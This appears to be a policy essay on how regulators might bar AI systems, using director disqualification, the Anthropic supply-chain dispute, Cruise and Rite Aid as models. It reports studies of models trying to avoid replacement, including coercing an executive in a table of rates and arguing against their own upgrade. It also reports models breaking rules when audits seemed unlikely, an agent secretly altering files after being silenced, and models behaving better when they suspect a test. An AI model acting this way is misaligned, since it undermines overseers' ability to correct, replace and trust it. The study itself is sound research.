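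Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone further. Its *First in the Region* (2025) presents its system, SKAI, as an independent board member "with voting rights" that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's annual report lists SKAI as a member from 26 September 2025. SKAI then took part in a meeting on the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. It is less clear how much SKAI's vote counts. In December 2025, a stock exchange notice, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025), put the board at "eight people", which may or may not include SKAI.

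Even a full vote would rarely decide the outcome on a board of that size. If the fund's owner removed SKAI from the board but the human directors kept relying on its analysis, SKAI would have about as much influence as before. An officer-and-director bar is therefore a poor model for AI. A British prohibition order is a better one, because it can forbid a specific function, such as overseeing compliance, regardless of job title.

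### Who has to obey the order?

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), point out that a robot cannot obey a court order unless somebody translates the order into code. The translation is especially difficult when a system has learned its behaviour from data, since even its developer may not know which change would produce the conduct the court wants. In practice, a judge has to give the order to the owner or designer.

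Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consider whether courts could convict an AI system when no person is to blame for a harm. They think lawyers could make sense of this, much as they have of convicting companies, and that it might deter developers. They still reject the idea because it would have serious drawbacks and require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

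Barring an AI system raises fewer problems than convicting one. The FCA can prohibit a financial adviser for incompetence without finding that the adviser meant harm, and a regulator could bar an AI system on the same ground. To enforce the bar, the regulator would need only a person or company able to switch the system off, and a penalty if they failed to do so.

### Five possible targets

A model is a trained AI system stored as parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that determine how it responds. A deployment is a model used in a particular role, with particular tools, instructions and permissions.

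Suppose a lender uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to approve loans of up to £20,000. The agent runs on version 4 of a developer's model. It reads each application, checks the applicant's bank statements and pays out the money without human approval. Over three months, it approves 200 loans based on forged statements.

The regulator could bar this deployment, all uses of version 4, all the developer's models, AI loan approval in general, or the lender. The right choice depends on the cause of the failure. If the lender instructed the agent to accept screenshots, the problem is this deployment. If version 4 misses forgeries wherever it is used, the problem isn't limited to this lender. A developer that hid poor test results may do so again with its next model. Perhaps no current AI system can spot a good forgery, in which case changing supplier won't help. And if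 the lender's staff reported the forgeries and managers ignored them, the lender would probably misuse any system.

The table shows how four ordinary changes would affect each bar. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on examples from one kind of work. Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run a copy.

| Target | New name | Fine-tuning | New version | Copy of public weights |
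|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment | Bar applies if it describes the system and the job | Doubtful | Doubtful | Other lenders can run it |
| One model version | Bar applies | Depends on whether it covers adapted models | Bar lapses in practice | Bar applies, but copies are hard to find |
| All of one developer's models | Bar applies | Depends on whether it covers adapted models | Bar applies | Bar applies, but the developer cannot recall copies |
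| A type of technology | Bar applies | Bar applies | Bar applies | Bar applies |
| The firm using it | Bar applies | Bar applies | Bar applies | Other firms can run it |

The broader bars are harder to escape, but they also exclude systems that have done nothing wrong.

### One deployment

Barring a deployment is the narrowest response and often a sensible one, because a developer's technology can behave differently in different settings. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some of its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of one tailored to government work. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Excluding Claude from every public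 health agency would have been an overreaction.

A regulator can also examine an AI deployment before it begins. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

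This is prior approval, like the fit and proper test for senior bankers, but the evidence is better. A regulator judges a banker mainly on past jobs, whereas Utah can watch the system do the job itself while a doctor is still there to catch mistakes. If the doctor finds no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be around 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 patients without one about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). After 500 patients without one, the rate could still be around 0.6% by the same reasoning.

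The calculation assumes that the same system treated all 500 patients. If a company replaces the model after patient 400, only the last 100 cases are direct evidence about the new one. A regulator copying Utah's approach for the loan agent should restart the count when the lender changes the model, and probably also when it gives the agent new tools or a higher lending limit.

### One version of a model

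A bar on version 4 would protect the customers of every lender that uses it, even under a new brand name. But it would not apply to version 5, which might have the same weakness if the developer trained it in much the same way. A court can disqualify a director for 15 years, but lenders may stop using a model version within a year, so how long the bar mattered would depend on the developer's release schedule.

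Fine-tuning is more awkward because the lender could train version 4 on 10,000 examples of real and forged statements, which might cure the problem, or change a handful of parameters just to claim that it had a different model. A bar that covered no adapted models would be easy to evade, but one that covered all of them permanently would also exclude a repaired model. The best rule is probably to cover every adapted model until the company shows, with test results, that the fault has gone, much as the burden falls on a prohibited person who asks the FCA to lift an order.

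The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has approved individual versions of Claude before using them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and the companies that host the model tested a new version's security and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. The department would not have used a version that failed.

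### Every model from one developer

In March 2026, the department went much further and excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. It ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days, so renaming Claude or releasing a new version would not have avoided the exclusion.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic let the department use Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

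The department's case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be depending on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch, could not see the department's requests to Claude, and could not alter a model once the department was running it. It said its limits on use existed only in the contract.

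The department had used two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. On 27 August, the federal district court in northern California set aside the designation under one law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

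On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a broader 2018 law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The vote was 2–1. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It did not think the lack of a kill switch decided the case, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not rely for ever on models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and subversion, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

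The majority was right that barring the present model is useless if the danger lies in what a developer may put into its next one. But the department tested each version before using it, so it could have rejected a bad one and kept running the old one in the meantime. The California judge found nothing in the government's records to explain why this would not be enough. The appeals court reasoned that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. This explains why he might not want to separate safe uses from unsafe ones, but not why testing each model would fail.

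Unpredictability is an even weaker reason for singling out one developer. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits models from Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, with which the department signed a deal. Anthropic differed in refusing a contract term. The California judge noted that the department was free to buy from someone else for that reason, without declaring the company a danger.

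On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The exclusion stands for now, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree to rehear it.

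The case also raises the question of how far a bar on a developer extends. Some defence contractors sell products that contain Claude, while others have used Claude to help create products that may work without it. Hegseth's first announcement avoided this distinction by forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the California judge held that he had no authority to do so.

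If the loan agent's weights were public, the risk of a lender running a downloaded copy on its own computers would similarly depend on why the regulator distrusts the developer. If the regulator is worried about what the developer will do next, the copy is fairly safe, because the developer can no longer change it. If the regulator thinks the developer trained the model badly, the copy is just as dangerous as the original.

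### A type of technology

In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It had used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes matching customers to people suspected of offences thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers around the store, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

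Rite Aid cannot escape this ban by renaming the system, buying a better version or changing supplier. Covering other suppliers matters because the FTC's complaint was mostly about Rite Aid's own conduct. The company had hired two outside firms to help build its database of suspects, filled it with poor-quality images, and failed to ask its technology vendors whether anyone had tested their products for accuracy. The ban extends to Rite Aid's online shop, according to Inside Privacy. But it binds only Rite Aid, so another retailer could have bought the same software the next day. The ban therefore combines two of the possible targets, a technology and a firm.

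The settlement also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Of the bars on people, only prison comes close to deletion in physical force. But a company would find it far easier to hide a computer file than a director, and deletion works only on copies that somebody admits to having.

A ban on a type of technology needs a clear definition. Most people can agree on what counts as facial recognition, but "AI loan approval" is much vaguer because lenders have used statistical formulas to score applicants for decades. A regulator could avoid arguing about which formulas count as AI by barring the function instead, for example by forbidding lenders to pay out any loan that a person has not approved.

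### The firm using the system

California restricted a function in this way when it suspended permits held by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public.

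The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives grounds concerning both the machine and the company. The department had decided that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Like Jes Staley's ban from senior posts in finance, the suspension was partly a response to misleading a regulator that depended on the company for information.

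Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the same software could stay on the road as long as a person could take over. This let Cruise gather evidence that the software had improved. The suspension had no fixed end date. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement and would not approve an application until the DMV was satisfied. In both respects, the suspension resembled the more sensible bars on people, such as Tariq Carrimjee's, which let him work in other parts of finance.

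The DMV addressed the suspension to Cruise LLC as the permit holder, so it did not apply to the technology itself. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. It merged Cruise's engineers with its own team. In October 2025, GM announced a system for private cars, due in 2028, that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. The system will combine GM's existing driver assistance with Cruise's technology, Electrek (2025) reported. GM has since begun testing it on motorways in California and Michigan with a driver ready to take over, according to Electrek.

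GM did not evade the suspension, since it has changed the product and is testing with drivers, which Cruise was always allowed to do. But someone who looked up the company named in the order would not find out where its software had gone. If the software still had a dangerous fault, a regulator would have to discover it again.

### What would a register have to record?

Britain's register of disqualified directors works because a name, a date of birth and an address usually identify one person. A register of barred AI systems would need more information, because several systems can share a brand name and the same system can go by several names.

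Alan Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggest giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot, an identifier that anyone dealing with it can use to look up relevant information. They think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects, including those that make financial transactions, which would include the loan agent. Tobin South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose extending the standards that websites already use for logging in, so that an agent would carry credentials proving who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do.

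Credentials would make a bar easier to enforce if banks and payment companies refused to deal with agents that lacked them. The regulator could then cancel the loan agent's credentials, and its payments would fail. But a lender could let the agent make every decision and have an employee log in and make the payments. Checking identities would not expose this arrangement, just as it does not expose the cousin who lends his name to a barred director.

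The EU's AI Act (2024) provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most systems for judging whether people are creditworthy. Suppliers must give the system's trade name, a reference that identifies it, and its status, including whether they have recalled it. This would be a useful starting point, but it is a list of products. For each barred system, a register would also have to record:

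- the function the bar forbids, and where it applies
- the companies that must obey it
- the developer, the version, and any earlier model from which someone adapted it
- a hash of the parameters
- the instructions, tools and permissions the system had when it failed
- whether the bar extends to fine-tuned models and later versions
- the failure that led to the bar, with test cases that reveal it
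- what a company must show to have the bar lifted

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Identical copies of a model have the same hash, so an inspector could use it to recognise an exact copy under a new name. But changing one of the model's billions of parameters produces a completely different hash. A lender that rents a model from a developer over the internet does not have the file, so it cannot calculate the hash and would have to trust the developer to say which version it was using and when that changed. The register would therefore need a rule obliging developers to tell their customers about versions and changes.

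The test cases would probably be more useful than the hash. An inspector who suspected that a lender was using a disguised copy of version 4 could give the lender's agent the same forged statements and see whether it approved the loans. If it did, the regulator would have good reason to stop it from approving loans, although the result would not prove that it was the barred model, since unrelated models can make the same mistake. The regulator would have to keep some of the forgeries secret, because a developer that had seen them all could train its model to reject those and still miss others.

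## Would barring an AI system prevent harm?

Suppose 1,000 lenders use the loan agent from the earlier example, all running version 4 of the same model, and each loses £100,000 a year because the agent fails to spot forged bank statements. Together they lose £100 million a year. Barring one lender's deployment would prevent at most £100,000 of that loss, while barring version 4 would apply to every copy.

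How much harm the wider bar prevents depends largely on two terms in the earlier formula. The first, e, is the share of the harm that still happens through evasion or displacement. The second, s, is the share of the rest that a replacement causes instead. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for all its customers, so e might be as low as 0.05. If the lenders then move to version 5, and it shares 90% of the fault (s = 0.9), the bar prevents 9.5% of the harm (0.95 × 0.1), or £9.5 million a year. If they move to a model that shares only 20% of the fault (s = 0.2), the bar prevents 76% (0.95 × 0.8), or £76 million a year.

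Perfect enforcement would raise the first figure only to 10%. The regulator should therefore put more effort into checking what replaces version 4 than into searching for hidden copies of it.

### Do copies share the same faults?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes ten agents that ran on one model and forecast the answers to 50 questions. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A serious fault in one lender's agent is a good reason to check every other agent that uses version 4.

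It does not prove that they all have the fault, because behaviour also depends on instructions. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models acting as loan officers recommended different interest rates for applicants of different races, but the gaps were generally smaller with an expanded prompt than with a simple one. Some agents also keep a memory of earlier tasks, and *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) examines how bias can build up there. A lender that gave the old agent's memory to version 5 might pass on a fault even if version 5 were sound.

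### Does the fault survive in the next version?

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested models from five developers over 13 months. Each model read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. After a year, only one of the four original models was still available for testing under its old name, and its preference had shrunk by about a fifth. The successors had the same preference to different degrees.

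Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, since a degree may be useful information for an investor. But if a regulator objected to it, barring one of these models would achieve little, because the developers probably all trained on data in which investors favoured elite graduates.

Other faults are less persistent. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared successive model versions from four developers on undesirable traits such as flattering the user, and the newer version scored better in 26 of 30 comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no sign that the models it tested reproduced a well-known human bias in treating pain, at least in a short and tightly controlled task. Later training had probably removed that bias. Some of the same model families still show bias in recruitment and other tasks.

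Newer models can also be worse than their predecessors. According to *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), stereotyping did not fall steadily over five generations of OpenAI models and often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attempts to draw out harmful answers succeeded more often with newer GPT and Claude models than with their predecessors, and less often with newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The value of s varies between faults and is probably lower for those that developers know about and have tried to remove, which is a reason to publish the details of each failure.

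Fine-tuning can reduce a model's harmful behavior or make it worse. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that an early version of one Google model approved every mortgage application regardless of credit risk. After further training, the model took credit scores into account and treated applicants with typically Black and White names alike, although the paper still reports bias in the model's internal workings. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. A lender that used fine-tuning to fix the forgery problem might therefore introduce a new problem.

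Faults may also pass to a model that learns from another model's output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains that such a "student" can inherit its teacher's traits, including harmful ones, even after someone has filtered every visible trace of them from the data. This happens when both models start from the same parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a weaker effect between models that had less in common. They gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained students on the lists. Where the preference clearly transferred, the student's probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points if the two models were identical at the start, but by only 2.5 points if they had different designs.

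*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources, but Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small model without LoRA. A preference for bears is very different from a failure to notice forged bank statements, so these experiments justify testing a barred model's students, particularly those with the same starting parameters, but not barring them automatically.

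Switching to a rival developer's model may not solve the problem either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected.

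A regulator can avoid this dispute by measuring s directly. In the earlier example, where one lender's agent approved 200 loans based on forged statements, the regulator could give the same 200 applications to every likely replacement. If version 5 approves 180 of them, it shares 90% of the fault. If a competitor's model approves 40, it shares 20%. The regulator should also test forgeries that version 4 caught, because the competitor's model may have different weaknesses. If that model would approve another 60 of those over the same period, it would approve 100 bad loans in total and s would be 0.5. Nobody can test a barred director's successor this way before the successor starts work.

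### How do models act when told they will be replaced?

Removing a model from a role stops it from doing further harm in that role, but the prospect of removal would deter harm only if it changed the model's behaviour beforehand. When researchers told models that they were about to lose their role, some of the models tried to prevent it.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models played an agent that managed a fictional company's email. The agent learned that the company would replace it later that day and found compromising information about the executive responsible. The researchers closed off the honest ways of objecting, then counted how often each model tried to coerce the executive. In one version, the replacement had goals opposed to the agent's assigned goals, while in another it had the same goals and performed better. The table gives rates from 100 runs for some of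 the models.

| Model | Replacement with opposed goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

No model tried coercion in a control version with no replacement and no conflict of goals. But in a related test, every model leaked confidential documents at least occasionally because of a conflict of goals alone, even after being assured that it would keep its role.

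The experiment was artificial, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats it as weak evidence of self-preservation. Models sometimes reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own, and the only way to pursue the goal in the scenario was to act harmfully. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is also sceptical about a separate experiment in which models learned that their next step would trigger a shutdown, because most showed little sign of resisting.

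On the other hand, the artificial setting may have made the models look better. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It attempted coercion in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder test of 23 models, many of them newer. Each model considered the same software upgrade twice, once as the installed system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended against the upgrade in the first role but for it in the second. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2, so this tendency can grow from one version to the next. The tendency was weaker when the prompt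 presented the successor as a continuation of the same system.

Some of these models may just have argued for whichever side the prompt assigned them. Either way, a company should not rely on an AI system's advice about whether to replace that system.

Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the two lowest rates among the 23 models. They were also the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios built like its replacement tests, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). That training may have taught them to handle this kind of question without changing how they behave elsewhere.

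### Can a penalty deter a model or its developer?

None of these experiments tests deterrence, because a deterrent has to be avoidable and the company was going to replace the model however well it behaved. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) came closer in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, where they gave 12 models a purchasing job and a rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule was a plain command, ten of the 12 always obeyed it. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Five models still complied every time.

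The fine would have fallen on the company, so this doesn't show how a model would respond to a threat against itself. Choosing the cheapest uncertified supplier also saved exactly $2,400, and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule made financial sense. The models that switched made the calculation economists expect of a self-interested firm, which is worse for a purchasing agent than following the rule. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a chance to punish other players made people contribute more to a common fund, but made AI agents contribute slightly less.

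Developers could try to build models that fear removal. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that adding them could lead a system to resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Noam Kolt gives a similar warning in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Building such models would be a bad trade, because a model can be switched off without its cooperation, and one that feared removal would have a reason to interfere.

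The developer is a much better target for deterrence, because it loses revenue when customers have to stop using its model. If it sees a 10% chance of a bar that would cost it £50 million, it has reason to spend up to £5 million to avoid it. But a bar costs little if it covers only a version the developer was about to retire anyway. Facchini found that developers promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing models, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. To deter a developer, the bar would have to cover later versions until they pass a test, or come with a fine.

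Some developers correct harmful behaviour without a bar on their systems. Anthropic changed its safety training after its own tests exposed the coercion problem. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have had perfect scores on those tests, although the company still regards the wider problem as unsolved. Publicity alone may not persuade every developer to act, because a company that advertises its concern for safety has more to lose from such findings than one that does not.

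### Repair or exclusion?

A repair that removes 80% of a fault prevents as much harm as switching to a model that shares 20% of it, and the lenders can keep a system they know. But it is hard to tell whether the repair has worked. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations like the replacement tests, and the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and seemed to improve its behaviour in a wider range of situations.

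Training an AI system on situations close to a test can stop it from misbehaving in that test without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted coercion in the replacement test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 did. This is another reason for a regulator to keep some of its test cases secret.

Narrowing the agent's permissions is quicker. The lender could let the agent read applications but have an employee approve each payment, which would contain the forgery problem the same day. A written instruction is weaker. In the 2025 experiment, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal information as leverage cut its rate of coercion from 96% to 37%.

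The restriction also has to remove the permission that would let the system do harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an AI research agent had objected to an experiment. Its manager stopped it from posting in the discussion channel but left it able to change the project's files. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other 11 models never did so, though most sometimes intervened openly without permission. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures do not rank the models fairly. They do suggest that stopping an agent from voicing objections is a poor safeguard if it can still do the damage.

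If narrower permissions would not contain the fault, the regulator should withdraw the model and test it again after repair. A fixed term would make little sense, because a stored model does not change the way a director may during a five-year ban. The exclusion should end when the developer shows that a repaired version no longer has the fault, or that the original never had it.

The evidence can be better than any a barred adviser could offer, because a model can process real applications alongside human staff without the power to approve them. The regulator could mix in 300 new forgeries. If the model catches them all, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, by the same reasoning as in the Utah pilot, because a model that missed 1% of forgeries would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

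Passing a test is the best evidence that a fault has been fixed when the fault was a lack of skill. A model that cannot recognise forgeries can't pass a test of that skill, unless its developer has already seen the test. Misconduct is harder to rule out, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4's results suggest. After misconduct, a model should return with limited permissions and people checking its work, and gain more authority only after a long record in real use.

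One test is not enough in either case. Fraser and colleagues found that safety results varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the way they fine-tuned a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends repeating tests after every adjustment, because there is not yet a reliable way to certify that a model stays safe after fine-tuning. Facchini proposes that every response identify the version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

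### The cost of barring the wrong model

A person who is wrongly barred loses a livelihood, but wrongly barring a model mostly harms its users, and it can harm all of them at once.

Suppose the regulator suspects version 4 but isn't sure. If the fault is real, it costs each lender about £1,900 a week (£100,000 ÷ 52). Suspending the agent costs each lender £950 a week in overtime and delayed loans, and the staff who take over catch every forgery. Suspension is worthwhile if the fault is more likely than not (950 ÷ 1,900 = 0.5). The number of lenders doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both costs equally.

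The number of lenders matters when they all depend on the same fallback. If 1,000 of them try to hire temporary staff in the same week, the cost might rise to £1,700 each, and the regulator would need to be about 90% sure (1,700 ÷ 1,900). It could keep the cost down by suspending the agent in stages, starting with the largest loans. It could also require lenders to keep enough trained staff to manage without it for a few days, although they would have to pay for this even if the regulator never suspended the agent.

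Suddenly stopping an AI system is dangerous in some services, such as ambulance dispatch, where the work can't wait. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses a design for AI systems that accept being switched off, and notes that it works only if the surrounding services can reach a safe state. For systems in such services, the regulator should require a tested fallback before deployment, because it will be too late to arrange one when a fault appears.

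A bar can also push everyone towards the same few alternatives. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About one applicant in five received no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) if the employers had chosen independently at random. Loan applicants could face the same problem after a bar if many lenders switched to the same model and repeated its mistaken refusals.

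Wrongly barring an AI model is easier to reverse than wrongly barring a director, because a developer can restore a stored model in hours, while a director who wins an appeal has already lost years in office. Some customers will still have signed contracts with a competitor before the bar is lifted, so a developer should be able to demand a new test within days.

### Would it be better to bar the people or the firm?

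The people who choose, test and supervise an AI system can fear being barred, and they will probably still be in charge when the next version arrives. If a lender's managers ignored staff who reported forgeries, barring version 4 would achieve almost nothing at that lender. Barring the managers, or stopping that lender from using automated approval, would deal with the cause without affecting the other 999 lenders.

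But if the fault is in version 4, barring those managers leaves the other 999 lenders exposed, and whoever takes over at the first lender inherits the same agent. Barring the developer's executives might improve version 5 without affecting the copies of version 4 already in use. Barring people is also slow, as the delays in British disqualification show, while a developer can switch off a model it hosts within a day. And there may be nobody who deserves to be barred, since a careful developer can test a model thoroughly and still miss a fault.

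Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that acting against people will not be enough, because AI agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. The company would need a digital certificate for every legally recognised action and would lose money if it caused harm. They expect the AI systems to obey the law to keep the resources they need for their goals.

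Like the credentials discussed earlier, the certificate would be useful even if the rest of the theory is wrong. The financial incentive is riskier. It would work only on systems that pursue lasting goals. Those systems also have the most reason to resist a shutdown, and the incentive would give them money to help them do so.

The regulator should usually choose its target based on the pattern of failures. If version 4 misses forgeries at hundreds of unrelated lenders, the model is the likely cause, and the regulator should withdraw it even if nobody is to blame. If only 20 of the 1,000 lenders have trouble, the regulator should look first at how those 20 set up and supervised their agents. If the developer knew about the fault and hid it, the regulator should withdraw the model and also seek to bar the people responsible, since they would otherwise decide what to disclose about version 5.
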